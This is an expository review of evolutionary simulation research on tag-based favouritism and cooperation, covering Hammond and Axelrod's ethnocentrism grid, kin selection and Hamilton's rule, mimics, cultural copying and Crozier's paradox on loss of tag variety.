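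## Why does tag-based favouritism last when neighbours are relatives?

Jansen and van Baalen represented population structure as a fixed chance of meeting one's own type. In a real neighbourhood, that chance changes as families grow, spread and meet. Hammond and Axelrod (2006) simulated this process on a grid in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*. Agents could treat their own colour better than, worse than or the same as other colours. About three-quarters of them ended up helping only their own colour, although mimics could arise at any time.

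### A grid with four colours

Each site on the 50-by-50 grid holds at most one agent. The grid's edges wrap around, so every site has four neighbours. An agent inherits three traits: its colour, whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. The two helping traits allow four strategies.

| Strategy | Helps own colour | Helps other colours | Share of agents at the end |
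|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 76% |
| Altruist | Yes | Yes | 13% |
| Egoist | No | No | 9% |
| Cosmopolitan | No | Yes | 2% |

Agents in this program can help or refuse others of their own colour, whereas agents in the 2001 program had to help others with the same tag. The three traits mutate separately, so the offspring of a red ethnocentric agent can be a red egoist, which is a mimic.

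The grid starts empty, and one immigrant with random traits arrives each period. Each agent may then help each of its neighbours. An agent begins the period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Each donation it makes lowers that chance by 1 percentage point, and each donation it receives raises it by 3, so b/c is 3. An agent can reproduce only if a site next to it is empty for the offspring, and each inherited trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating. At the end of the period, every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

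Hammond and Axelrod ran the simulation ten times, for 2,000 periods each, and averaged the results over the last 100 periods. Although 89% of agents helped their own colour, the donation rate was 74% because most of them refused to help other colours. The two figures are consistent if about four in five pairs of neighbours had the same colour. Hammond and Axelrod also presented the model that year in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, as an account of favouritism among human groups.

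The result held under most changes to the settings. Halving or doubling the width of the grid or the rates of immigration, mutation and death still left at least 83% of agents helping their own colour. The donation rate was 78.1% with two colours instead of four, and 69.1% when agents misjudged one match in ten. Helpers even took over a grid that started full of egoists and received no immigrants, and the donation rate reached 77.1%.

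Helpers did much better on the grid than against the "medium cheaters" on Shutters and Hales's ring, even though b was ten times c on the ring. A likely reason is that the higher scorer always won on the ring, so saving the cost of one donation could decide who reproduced. The same saving raises a mimic's chance of reproducing by only one percentage point on the grid.

### What colours add to living near relatives

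Hammond and Axelrod also ran versions without colours, in which an agent helped either everybody or nobody, and versions in which agents met at random.

| Condition | Donation rate without colours | Donation rate with colours |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings | 4.6% | 14.5% |
| Local meetings | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| Local meetings, doubled cost | 14.0% | 56.1% |
| Half of meetings local, half random | 44.4% | 57.5% |

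Colours had little effect by themselves. With random meetings, less than a fifth of the population became ethnocentric, which is below the quarter expected by chance. At the standard cost of helping, living near relatives was enough to sustain cooperation, and adding colours did not raise the donation rate. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* also reports that removing groups from the model increases cooperation. Colours made a large difference only when this cost was high or when strangers often met.

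At least half the population helped as long as c was no more than 47% of b without colours, or 78% with them. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of colours, because it counts an agent that refuses three colours out of four as a helper. The donation rates in the table don't have that problem, and they still differ by a factor of four with c doubled.

### How the grid holds mimics back

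A lone red mimic among red helpers receives four donations and makes none, so its chance of reproducing is 24%. Each helper next to it makes four donations and receives three, so that helper's chance is 17%.

But the mimic's offspring settle beside it and don't help it. Suppose mimics fill a three-by-three block of sites. The one in the centre receives no help and has a 12% chance of reproducing. Those in the middle of each side have one helper next to them and a 15% chance, and those at the corners have two helpers and an 18% chance. The average is 16%, already below the 17% chance for helpers just outside the block.

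As red mimics multiply, they form a region of their own, which eventually borders a region of another colour, such as blue. Hammond and Axelrod argue that the mimics lose at this border. Red helpers still help them, but blue ethnocentric agents refuse to, while continuing to help one another. The blues therefore reproduce more often and fill most of the sites that empty along the border.

Payoffs are easy to compare along a straight border with every site occupied, because each agent there has three neighbours on its own side and one on the other.

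| Cost of a donation | Red helper facing red mimics | Red mimic facing red helpers | Blue helper facing red mimics | Red mimic facing blue helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (standard) | 17% | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| 2 points (doubled) | 13% | 15% | 15% | 12% |

At the standard cost, red helpers can hold this border against red mimics without the blues. At the doubled cost, they lose to the red mimics, but blue helpers still beat those mimics. In general, helpers beat mimics of their own colour if 3b − 4c exceeds b, that is, if c is less than half of b. They beat mimics of another colour whenever b exceeds c. Real borders are ragged and have gaps, so these limits are only rough. But the first limit is close to the 47% at which helpers without colours lost their majority, and the calculation explains why colours mattered little at the standard cost and much more at the doubled one.

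The versions without colours also test Hammond and Axelrod's explanation. Everyone in them is in effect the same colour, so no helper can refuse a mimic. At the doubled cost, the donation rate fell to 14%.

Reds may still lose their helpers in this process, but helping itself survives because another colour takes over the ground. In a well-mixed population, helpers had to wait for a mutant with a new tag to appear and then find a partner. On the grid, a group with another tag is often already next to them. This requires at least two colours at all times, and mutation and immigration keep supplying them.

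Ethnocentric agents prevail without having the most offspring. A mimic always has a better chance of reproducing than a helper with the same neighbours, but its disadvantage appears a generation later, when its offspring are one another's neighbours. Hammond and Axelrod conclude that ethnocentric agents have more grandchildren on average, and compare this to R. A. Fisher's explanation of sex ratios, which also depends on counting grandchildren.

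### How closely related are neighbours?

Two years earlier, Axelrod, Hammond and the biologist Alan Grafen had run a similar simulation that tracked relatedness directly, reported in *Altruism via kin-selection strategies that rely on arbitrary tags* (2004). It used the same grid, costs and benefits, and four tags that they described as scents. The population stayed at 2,000 agents, which left a fifth of the sites empty. After each round of births, the program removed agents at random to restore that number and placed the surviving offspring as close to their parents as it could. An offspring with no free site next to its parent was placed further away, whereas in the 2006 program it would not have been born.

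Averaged over 30 runs, 76.6% of agents favoured their own tag and 91.0% of choices were cooperative. This cooperation required both that offspring settle near their parents and that agents interact with their neighbours. When either settlement or interaction was random, fewer than 1% of choices were cooperative.

Tags mattered more in the 2004 program than in the 2006 model. When all tags looked alike, cooperation fell from 91.0% to 15.6%, although the cost of helping (c) was only a third of the benefit (b). At the same cost and benefit, the 2006 grid without colours had a donation rate of 75.3%. The difference probably comes from where offspring settled. In the 2004 program, some landed far from home, so a neighbour was less likely to be a relative and a shared tag added more information. Crowding also lowered cooperation, even when tags were visible. Cooperation was 95.8% when 40% of the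 sites were empty, and 60.0% when only 10% were empty and offspring had to travel further.

Relatedness, the statistical measure described earlier, was zero for everyone at the start, when agents stood at random sites. After 25 generations, it was 0.626 between neighbours with the same tag and still about zero between neighbours with different tags. By generation 2,000, the figures were 0.328 and −0.047.

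The threshold in Hamilton's rule, c/b, is one-third here. Neighbours with the same tag were far above that level at generation 25 and almost exactly at it by generation 2,000. Neighbours with different tags never came near it. (A negative value would mean that they were less alike than two agents picked at random, but with a standard error of 0.074, −0.047 is indistinguishable from zero.)

Neighbours with different tags are usually not close relatives, because they stand on either side of a border between two families, each of which grew from its own founder. They are close relatives only if one of them, or a recent ancestor, had a mutated tag.

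Neighbours with the same tag are close relatives at first, because small clusters consist of parents, offspring and siblings. Axelrod and colleagues attribute the later decline in relatedness to the size of the clusters. Agents deep inside a cluster receive the most help and have the most offspring, which compete for the few gaps nearby. Many offspring end up some distance from their parents, and a larger cluster lets them land further away but still inside it. Two neighbours in a large cluster may therefore belong to distant branches of the same family. Scott and colleagues found a similar decline in their model of separate groups, where a match on a common tag is weak evidence of kinship because most agents share the tag.

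Feedback stops the decline in relatedness near c/b. While relatedness is above one-third, helping spreads and the clusters of helpers grow, which lowers relatedness. If relatedness fell well below one-third, non-helpers would spread.

At the end, about 91% of agents carried the gene for helping their own tag. With a relatedness of 0.328, roughly 94% of a helper's same-tag neighbours are then helpers, compared with 61% of a mimic's. This difference of 0.33 is the assortment defined at the beginning. Multiplied by the benefit b of 3 points, it almost exactly equals the cost of 1 point. A mimic therefore loses about as much by having fewer helpers around it as it saves by not helping.

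The match between relatedness and c/b is weaker evidence for the cluster explanation than it looks. When a helping gene is neither spreading nor declining, its costs and benefits must balance, apart from a small effect of mutation, so relatedness would have ended up near one-third whatever had lowered it. Axelrod and colleagues inferred the role of cluster size but did not test it separately. Another of their results does fit the explanation, since cooperation was only 67.5% on a grid of 100 by 100 sites, where clusters have room to grow larger.

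### Hamilton's rule with two helping traits

Because agents have one gene for treating their own tag and another for treating other tags, Axelrod and colleagues had to extend Hamilton's rule. Selection on either gene depends on the donations that it causes itself. It also depends on the donations that the other gene causes, if the two genes tend to occur in the same agents. For the gene for helping one's own tag, the change in frequency is proportional to

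V₁(r₁b − c) + V₀β(r₁₀b − c).

Here r₁ is relatedness at this gene between neighbours with the same tag, and r₁₀ is relatedness at the same gene between agents that help and receive help across tags. V₁ and V₀ measure how much the population varies in its opportunities for each kind of help, and β measures how strongly the two genes occur together. In the simulation, the second term was small enough to ignore. With r₀ as the relatedness between neighbours with different tags, favouritism spreads when

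r₁b > c > r₀b.

At generation 25, r₁b was 1.9 points and r₀b about zero, while c was 1 point.

The rule takes this simple form partly because offspring in the 2004 program did not have to compete for the site next door. Sigmund points out that limited dispersal alone does not guarantee more cooperation, because neighbours who could help each other also compete for space. Scott and colleagues include this competition in their version of the rule, rb − c − (b − c)r′ > 0, where r′ is the helper's relatedness to the agents that lose their places. If b is 3, c is 1 and r′ is 0.2, relatedness between partners with the same tag must exceed 0.47 instead of 0.33. The 2006 model also includes this kind of competition, since an agent can reproduce only into an empty site beside it.

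### Is tag-based helping kin selection?

The case for kin selection is strong in these two grid models. Separate genes control tag and behaviour, so a red tag does not directly show whether its bearer helps. The tag is useful because red neighbours tend to share recent ancestors, and relatives tend to behave alike. When offspring scatter and neighbours are no longer relatives, helping disappears even though the tags are just as visible.

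The claim that tag-based helping is kin selection can mean two things. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha 2015) describes a broad sense in which any relevant genetic similarity counts as relatedness, so help between green beards is included. Almost any inherited helping that survives by means of tags would then be kin selection, and we would learn little about a particular case by calling it that.

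Birch and Okasha also describe a dispute over how much Hamilton's rule explains. Its most general version is true of any population, because it calculates b and c from the statistical association between genes and reproductive success. Critics, including Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, object that such a rule explains nothing, while its defenders value it for showing what separate models have in common. The objection has less force against Axelrod and colleagues, who designed their simulation so that b and c are the points an agent gains and loses. Relatedness, however, emerges from the simulation, so the rule accounts for the spread of helping at each stage but could not have predicted 0.626 or 0.328.

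The narrower meaning of kin selection, help between those who share ancestors, is more informative, particularly about mimics. Gardner and West showed that in a well-mixed population, a gene that suppresses helping but leaves the tag always gains against a green beard. Among relatives, carriers of this gene tend to have neighbours who also carry it and don't help them, so the gene spreads only if relatedness is below c/b.

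Common descent alone does not protect tag-based helping from mimics. In the 2001 simulation, matching tags also indicated kinship, but agents met partners from the whole population, so a mimic with the cluster's tag was as likely as a helper to meet a helper. Relatedness at the gene for helping was therefore about zero within the cluster. On the grid, a mimic's closest relatives are its neighbours, and it receives less help because they refuse to give it.

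### Descent by copying

When the 2001 simulation appeared, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak called its mechanism a form of kin selection. They wrote that it would be classical kin selection if parents passed on the tags genetically, and social kin selection if people inherited them through culture, as they might inherit a dress code.

The comparison works best when people acquire the tag and the helping from the same source. A child who picks up both an accent and a habit of doing favours from the same neighbours resembles an agent on the grid, and the accent is then some evidence of the habit. Genes normally pass both traits from parent to offspring, but people can copy the tag without the helping, as when someone buys a club tie. Cultural kin selection therefore also depends on whether people learn the two together, which neither the 2001 simulation nor the grid models tested.

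Researchers also lack an agreed formal definition of fitness, relatedness or altruism for cultural traits, as El Mouden, André and colleagues observe in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*. They propose one that uses the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. Axelrod and colleagues had used the same equation for genes.

The genetic version of this explanation may not describe human groups well. Studies of present-day hunter-gatherers by Kim Hill and colleagues, discussed in LSE's *The Philosophy of Social Evolution part 5* (2017), suggest that relatedness within bands is very low because people move between bands so often. If so, the similarity between neighbours would have to come largely from learning.

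Copying can also change which tags and strategies succeed. In *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018), agents copied one another within a generation, and changeable cultural markers replaced fixed ethnic ones as the usual basis for favouritism. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025), agents copied their neighbours' strategies on a grid with permanently empty sites. Agents who helped everyone largely displaced those who favoured their own tag when there were many tags, helpers gave up little and the empty sites were not too clustered.

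This would make sense if favouritism depends on descent, because Zhang and colleagues' agents copy a strategy without its tag, so a shared tag is weak evidence of where a neighbour's behaviour came from. But the agents also play a different game, the snowdrift game, in which an agent that helps and gets nothing back still does better than if both had refused. That alone makes indiscriminate helping less harmful to the helper.

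## Does favouritism cause the cooperation in the ethnocentrism models?

On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, most agents help only their own colour, and about three-quarters of meetings end in a donation. When Andrew Bausch removed the groups from the model in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015), cooperation increased. Favouritism can therefore spread through a population without being the reason its members cooperate. But when Hammond and Axelrod doubled the donor's loss from helping on the same grid, agents donated four times as often with colours as without them.

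### Removing the groups

Both findings can be right because colours have two opposite effects. They increase the number of helpers, since helpers can refuse mimics of other colours. But they also lead most helpers to refuse some of their neighbours, many of whom would have helped in return. Hammond and Axelrod recorded both the share of helpers and the donation rate, so the two effects can be separated. The last column below divides the donation rate by the share of helpers to show roughly how often a helper donates.

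| Condition | Helpers without colours | Helpers with colours | Meetings in which a helper gives, with colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cost | 74.4% | 89.0% | 83% |
| Doubled cost | 13.7% | 68.0% | 82% |
| Half of meetings random | 43.9% | 78.4% | 73% |

At the standard cost, colours multiply the number of helpers by 1.2, but each helper gives in only 83% of its meetings. The product is about 1, so the donation rate hardly changes. At the doubled cost, colours increase the number of helpers fivefold, which easily outweighs the refusals. On these figures, colours raise cooperation only if they increase the number of helpers by more than about a fifth. Where helpers already do well, the increase can be smaller than that, and removing the groups then raises cooperation, as Bausch found.

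Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One’s Children Close Fuels It*, tracked cooperation over time. They ran the grid with and without colours, and with offspring placed either beside their parents or at random, at six levels of benefit. Cooperation never took hold when offspring were placed at random, whether or not agents had colours. When offspring stayed close, cooperation rose to about the same peak with and without colours.

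The two versions diverged after about 300 periods, when the grid had filled up and clusters of helpers began to run into clusters of egoists. Cooperation stayed near its peak with colours but declined without them, and the decline was steeper the less a donation was worth. The final gap in cooperation was over 40% when b was twice c, and less than 10% when b was four times c. Kaznatcheev and Shultz concluded that living near relatives creates the cooperation and that tags maintain it.

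### Neighbours or relatives?

Bausch also varied the model's geography. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that small changes in where agents reproduce greatly affect how often favouritism evolves. For favouritism to evolve, agents must be very likely to meet close relatives, and local meetings alone are not enough.

Hales and Edmonds (2018), in *Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism*, cite a similar objection from Jansson, who reran the grid in 2013 and questioned whether it models ethnocentrism. On the standard grid, about 75% of neighbouring pairs descend from the same immigrant, as do 89% of neighbouring pairs of the same colour. Neighbouring relatives share a colour 95% of the time, so an agent that refuses to help other colours refuses many unrelated neighbours but very few relatives.

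If colour matters only as a sign of family, a better sign should replace it. When some agents could recognise common descent directly, they made up 76% of the final population, and ethnocentric agents only 16%. Raising the number of colours made colour a better sign of family, because each immigrant family was more likely to have its own. With 36 colours, agents that went by colour did almost as well as agents that recognised descent. When colour mutated in 30% of births, which made it a worse sign of family, altruists overtook ethnocentric agents.

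Larger neighbourhoods also weaken favouritism. The ethnocentric share peaked at 77% when each agent had six neighbours and fell to 48% with sixteen, the same as the egoists' share. Letting agents seek out their own colour did not help in a population without geography, where agents of the same colour were mostly strangers. When four colours were equally common and half of an agent's meetings were with its own colour, only 16% of agents became ethnocentric and 63% were egoists.

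The 89% somewhat overstates how well colour predicts help. Two agents can descend from the same immigrant hundreds of periods back and still have inherited different behaviour. In the earlier simulation that measured relatedness at the helping gene itself, relatedness between same-tag neighbours settled at about a third. The objection to the word "ethnocentrism" is still a good one, because people favour strangers who share their accent or religion, whereas these agents spend their lives among parents, offspring and cousins.

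### Exploiting altruists or containing mimics

Altruists, who help every colour, benefit from living near relatives just as ethnocentric agents do, yet ethnocentric agents outnumber them by about five to one. *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?* (Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, 2009) compared two explanations. One is that ethnocentric agents exploit altruists of other colours, taking their help and giving none. The other is that ethnocentric agents are better at containing free riders, here the egoists and the cosmopolitans (who help only other colours).

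Blue ethnocentric agents exploit red altruists along a straight border, where each agent has three neighbours of its own colour and one of the other. At the standard cost, a red agent on the border has a 17% chance of reproducing and a blue agent has a 21% chance. The gap of four percentage points is b + c, because the blue agent receives a donation worth b and saves c by not returning it. Away from the border, the two strategies behave identically.

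The timing of the altruists' decline fits both explanations. In 50 simulated worlds, altruists kept pace with ethnocentric agents until about period 300, when the population levelled off at just under 1,600. Altruists then declined. Before period 300, clusters seldom touched, and which strategy led depended on chance. Altruists were clearly ahead for a time in 16 of the 50 worlds, but ethnocentric agents won in all of them.

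Shultz and colleagues also found that, after period 300, the numbers of ethnocentric agents and altruists had a correlation of −0.992, which did not change when they controlled for the number of egoists. They took this as evidence of direct exploitation, but the evidence is weak. The total population was by then almost constant and these two strategies made up about nine-tenths of it, so when one grew, the other more or less had to shrink.

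In their better test, they removed strategies from the simulation. The numbers below are averages over ten worlds, from a fuller analysis the same three researchers completed in 2013.

| Strategies allowed | Ethnocentric | Altruist | Egoist | Cosmopolitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 |
| All but egoists and cosmopolitans | 1,369 | 257 | – | – |
| All but ethnocentric agents | – | 1,368 | 115 | 150 |
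| All but altruists | 1,395 | – | 139 | 32 |
| Altruists and egoists | – | 1,517 | 143 | – |
| Ethnocentric agents and egoists | 1,414 | – | 157 | – |

The simulation in the second row had no free riders to contain, but ethnocentric agents still outnumbered altruists by about five to one, the same ratio as in the full simulation. Their advantage over altruists must therefore come from exploiting them.

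The last two rows do not fairly compare altruists with ethnocentric agents, although the remaining rows seem to show that both contain free riders equally well. The program ignored any mutation that produced a forbidden strategy, so an altruist could become an egoist only if both traits changed at once, which happens in at most one birth in 40,000. An ethnocentric agent becomes an egoist if one trait changes, which happens in about one birth in 200. Altruists in the fifth row therefore faced almost no mimics from their own families.

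The third row is fairer because an altruist needs only one mutation to become a cosmopolitan, which gives nothing to its own colour. Altruists made up 84% of the population in that row, compared with 89% for ethnocentric agents in the fourth row, so altruists can resist mimics fairly well when b is three times c.

The results at lower benefits are less clear. The three researchers report that altruists still did well against free riders when b was only 1.5 times c. At that ratio, only 14% helped in Hammond and Axelrod's version without colours, where everybody who helps is in effect an altruist. The blocked mutations may explain part of the conflict. Kaznatcheev and Shultz's runs support Hammond and Axelrod's result, since cooperation without colours declined when help was worth little.

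In *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism*, Kaznatcheev (2010) replaced ethnocentric agents with altruists without forbidding any strategy. He lowered the chance of reproduction for every ethnocentric or cosmopolitan agent, because both types have to tell colours apart. Agents started each period with a 10% chance of reproducing, and each donation lowered the donor's chance by 1 percentage point and raised the recipient's by 2.5. Altruists took the lead once the penalty for telling colours apart reached between 0.4 and 0.45 points. An agent saves about that much by refusing to donate to one neighbour every two or three periods, so favouritism lasts only if the penalty is very small.

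As altruists rose from about 200 agents to about 1,000, the donation rate fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Altruists refuse nobody, so free riders must have caused the drop, and egoists were about five times as common in a world dominated by altruists. Kaznatcheev concluded that ethnocentric agents beat altruists because of exploitation, and that cooperation is higher when they do because free riders are contained.

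Kaznatcheev and Shultz later qualified the first half of this. In the version without colours, helpers declined after the grid filled up, even though there were no ethnocentric agents to exploit them. So altruists in a crowded world decline anyway if helping lowers their own chance of reproducing too much. Ethnocentric agents avoid this decline because they can refuse to help outsiders, and they also benefit from the help altruists give them.

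Favouritism can therefore sustain cooperation only by containing mimics. Exploiting altruists just determines who helps, and it makes the helpers less generous. When helping has a low cost, the effect of this exploitation dominates and the groups can be removed without reducing cooperation, but removing them when the cost is high lets mimics invade.

### Tags as a reason to refuse

In *Evil green beards* (2014), Julián García, Matthijs van Veelen and Arne Traulsen found this darker use of tags in a more general setting, which combined tags with different degrees of assortment due to population structure. When assortment was low, periods of tag-based helping alternated with periods of no helping, which is the cycle of green beards and mimics. When assortment was high, helping did not depend on tags, but agents still used them to withhold help from those with a different tag.

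Even then, indiscriminate helpers can be invaded. Suppose everyone is a red altruist, b is 1 and c is 0.1, so the reds earn 0.90 per meeting. Now add a rare blue type that helps only blues, and suppose that population structure makes a third of its meetings with other blues. A blue agent earns 0.90 in those meetings and 1.00 in the rest, where reds help it and it gives nothing back. Its average is 0.97, so the blue type spreads. It would spread at any level of assortment short of complete, because a blue agent saves c whenever it meets a red.

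The blue newcomer has its own tag and helps those who share it, so it is not a mimic. It resembles the intolerant invaders in the 2001 simulation. After it takes over, agents still cooperate with each other but are no longer generous to strangers.

### Helping only those who are different

Cosmopolitans did badly on the original grid because they help only other colours and so refuse to help their own offspring, which live next to them. The strategy does better if colour does not indicate kinship, or if there are only two colours, so that "different" means one particular group. *Green-beard effect predicts the evolution of traitorousness in the two-tag Prisoner's dilemma* (2011) concerns the two-colour case and calls the cosmopolitan strategy "traitorousness".

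Flaig and Houy (2021), in *Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels*, broke the link between tags and family by giving every newborn one of two tags at random. Agents still inherited their strategy. With b at 4.2 and c at 1, cosmopolitans made up close to 40% of the population and egoists about half. When agents also inherited their tags, cosmopolitans made up only about 10%.

Ethnocentric agents and cosmopolitans had the same average score at the start, as expected when tags are random and carry no information about a neighbour's behaviour. But in a version with only these two strategies, cosmopolitans averaged 1.12 offspring in the first generation and ethnocentric agents 0.88. Reproduction depended on scoring higher than one's neighbours, and the scores of ethnocentric agents and their neighbours were correlated differently from those of cosmopolitans and theirs. The correlations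 probably differed because an ethnocentric agent gives to neighbours with its own tag. Those neighbours benefit from the same nearby donors, so they are its strongest rivals when it is doing well.

The result holds only for a narrow range of benefits, mutation rates and strengths of selection, and it disappears when agents have four neighbours instead of eight.

Movement can also keep colours mixed. In *Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation* (Ichinose, Saito and colleagues, 2015), each agent had one of two fixed colours and could move to an empty site if it disliked the colours around it. Agents copied their best-scoring neighbour's behaviour but not its colour. With no temptation to withhold help, agents helped their own colour and lived apart from the other. As the temptation grew, egoists exploited these clusters, and helpers survived by favouring the other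 colour in a maze-like mixture of the two. At still higher temptation, helpers went back to favouring their own colour, and at the highest levels no clear pattern remained.

The same setting could sometimes produce either arrangement. At one low temptation value, 91 of 100 runs ended in segregation. The colour an agent should favour therefore depended partly on how the agents happened to be placed at the start.

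### Marks that people can change

Hales and Edmonds removed geography and birth. Their 1,000 agents copied others who scored higher, as people might within a single generation. Each agent had a fixed ethnic marker, a cultural tag that it could change, and a rule for deciding who belonged to its group. The rule could refer to the marker, the tag, both or neither. An agent that copied another took on its tag, rule and behaviour, but not its marker.

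With two equally common ethnic markers and b twice c, agents donated in 91.7% of meetings. About 80% of agents defined their group by the cultural tag alone, 20% by the tag and ethnic marker together, and almost none by the ethnic marker alone. This is expected if a mark is useful only when it correlates with behaviour, because an agent's ethnic marker was unrelated to whom the agent had copied.

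The 20% is an average over populations with very different histories. Some had long periods when most agents required both marks and donations between ethnic groups nearly stopped, but total donations did not fall. Such a period could begin when a new cultural group happened to contain only one ethnicity. Requiring both marks puts such a group at no disadvantage while it is small, and as it grows it spreads the rule to others. With four ethnic markers, a chance match was less likely, and only about 4% of agents required both. In populations below 500, the share averaged about 40% and exceeded 90% in some runs.

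These simulations are better evidence about which marks agents will use than about whether marks are enough for cooperation. They assume that agents look for partners inside their own group and that cultural tags change ten times as often as behaviour. Both assumptions favour helpers, yet mimics still ruined every group within 500 rounds. Cooperation survived because new groups kept replacing the old ones, as in the well-mixed models with fast-changing tags.

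### Other grids, games and copying rules

The link between the cost of helping and the value of tags also holds under quite different rules. In *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, McAvity and colleagues used a full grid with eight neighbours per agent, and a copy of the highest-scoring agent nearby took over each site. Agents responded to a partner's tag without comparing it with their own. When the cost of helping, c, was below a quarter of the benefit, b, about 90% of choices were cooperative whether there was one tag or eight, and the rate was slightly lower with two or four tags than with one. When c was between a quarter and a half of b, more tags meant more cooperation. When c was more than half of b, cooperation disappeared unless there were eight tags, and even then it varied greatly between runs.

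The exact limits differ between the two grids. Four colours kept most agents helping on Hammond and Axelrod's grid until c reached 78% of b, but four tags gave no benefit on this grid once c exceeded 50% of b.

The link between favouritism and cost holds more consistently across models than the dominance of ethnocentric agents does. Zhang and colleagues studied the snowdrift game on a grid with permanently empty sites. With eight tags, scattered gaps and c at about 18% of b, close to 90% of agents were altruists. When c was about two-thirds of b, ethnocentric agents dominated with any number of tags and any arrangement of gaps. When c was about 95% of b, egoists dominated if there were only two tags and the gaps were clustered. In this model too, favouritism was most successful when c was an intermediate share of b. But altruists persisted when c was low, which they did not do in the ethnocentrism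 models.

The shape of the network also matters, and its effect depends on the number of tags. *Interplay between cooperation-enhancing mechanisms in evolutionary games with tag-mediated interactions* (2017) compared regular networks with small-world ones, in which a few links lead to distant agents. Refusals were about equally common in both when there were few tags, but more common in the regular network when there were more.

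De, Gelfand and colleagues found in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* that movement generally weakens favouritism. This fits the role of kinship, since agents that move away leave their relatives behind. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier model in which migration reduced ethnocentric helping only if agents moved far from home, and even then it remained the most common strategy.

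## Can a successful tag become too common to be useful?

Most of the simulated populations described so far had a steady supply of different tags from mutation or immigration. Without that supply, helping can eliminate the variety of tags it depends on. Agents with a common tag meet more partners that will help them, so they leave more offspring and their tag becomes even more common. Once every agent has the same tag, agents can no longer use it to tell one another apart.

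Biologists call this Crozier's paradox, after R. H. Crozier, who argued it in 1986 for marine invertebrates that recognise their own clones. He concluded that selection "for something else" must maintain these abilities. Many biologists later assumed that animals mostly recognise relatives by environmental cues, such as a song learnt in the nest. But as Scott and colleagues point out, researchers have also found recognition by inherited marks in animals, plants and microorganisms, so something must be preserving the variety of marks.

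### A tag that spreads without mimics

Suppose a quarter of an agent's meetings are with close relatives, which share its tag and behaviour, and the rest are with random members of the population. Every agent is red or blue and helps only its own colour, with b at 0.3 and c at 0.1. If 60% of agents are red, a red agent's partner is red in 70% of meetings (the 25% with relatives, plus 60% of the other 75%), while a blue agent's partner is blue in only 55%. Each match is worth b − c, or 0.2, so reds average 0.14 per meeting and blues 0.11. Reds therefore spread, although every agent is a helper.

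The average payoff rises from 0.128 to 0.20 by the time the last blue is gone. The table shows what happens if a rare family of red mimics appears at different stages.

| Share of reds | Blue helper's payoff | Red helper's payoff | Red mimic's payoff | Relatives among a red's matching partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.135 | 36% |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 29% |
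| 100% | none present | 0.20 | 0.225 | 25% |

Mimics get no help from their relatives, which are also mimics. While red is fairly rare, they lose more this way than they gain by not helping. As red becomes more common, more of their matching partners are unrelated helpers. Mimics start to do better than red helpers when two-thirds of the population is red, because the share of matching partners who are relatives has then fallen to a third, which equals c/b. If red has already replaced blue, no helpers of another colour remain to take over when the red ones decline. The paradox matters most where a tag helps to identify relatives, since mimics in a well-mixed population outscore helpers however rare the tag is.

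*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar loss of variety among simulated agents that learned to cooperate with kin and compete with others. No mutations occurred, so a gene variant disappeared for good when its last carrier died. In the asexual version, variety fell more slowly for about the first 100 steps when agents could detect kin, because relatives fought less and fewer agents died. Competition between families then intensified as the environment filled up, and variety fell faster than it did among agents that could not detect kin.

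### The conflict between helping and variety

Rousset and Roze derived the paradox mathematically for a population divided into groups. With two tags and weak selection, the change in one tag's share p has the same sign as

(2p − 1)(b − c).

However many tags there are, each donation takes c from one bearer of a tag and gives b to another bearer of the same tag. With two tags, if b exceeds c, the more common one spreads and the rarer one declines. Both would last only if c exceeded b, but then helping would not evolve. The same conflict therefore arises with any number of tags.

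Alan Grafen objected in 1990 that Crozier left out mimics, which could rescue rare tags by spreading among the bearers of common ones. The example shows why this is often not enough. When 80% of the population is red, blue helpers gain 0.08, while the average red gains 0.17 multiplied by the fraction of reds that help. More than half of the reds must therefore be mimics before blues do better than the average red, even if every blue is a helper. Recombination makes this harder by giving blue its own mimics, which helps explain why selection alone rarely preserved the tags in Rousset and Roze's model.

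*Crozier's effect and the acceptance of intraspecific brood parasites* reports a study of wasps whose females lay eggs in one another's nests, so the same individuals are both hosts and parasites. Researchers swapped offspring between nests and found no sign that females responded to inherited cues. They also found that rejecting foreign offspring wasted more parental investment than accepting them, as Crozier's argument requires. A rare inherited cue would lead to more of these wasteful rejections, so selection would remove it. This is consistent with the absence of genetic recognition, although the researchers did not observe a cue disappearing.

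### Mutation and local structure

Mutation can replace lost tags, but it may have to do so often. Suppose that helpers in the well-mixed model of *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* require an exact tag match and that behaviour rarely mutates. When tag mutations are rare, helpers are in the majority only if b/c exceeds roughly 3/(4M), where M is the average number of tag mutations per generation in the whole population. With one tag mutation every hundred generations, the threshold is about 75. The threshold approaches 1 when tags mutate very often and vary in at least two independent ways.

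Mutation can also create mimics. On the eight-tag grid in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, cooperation was high on average without mutation, even when helpers gave up more than half as much as recipients gained. With a mutation rate of 0.001 per gene, cooperation fell to about 10%. New tags and new helpers kept appearing, which stopped non-helpers from taking over completely, but they remained a large majority.

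Local structure also preserves variety, because a tag can be common in one place and rare in another. In Axelrod and colleagues' grid model, this let helpers with one tag hold back egoists with another. But the model also included mutation, at rates between 0.0005 and 0.002, and Rousset and Roze consider its standard rate of 0.001 high. Cooperation fell from 95.8% at the lowest mutation rate to 80.2% at the highest.

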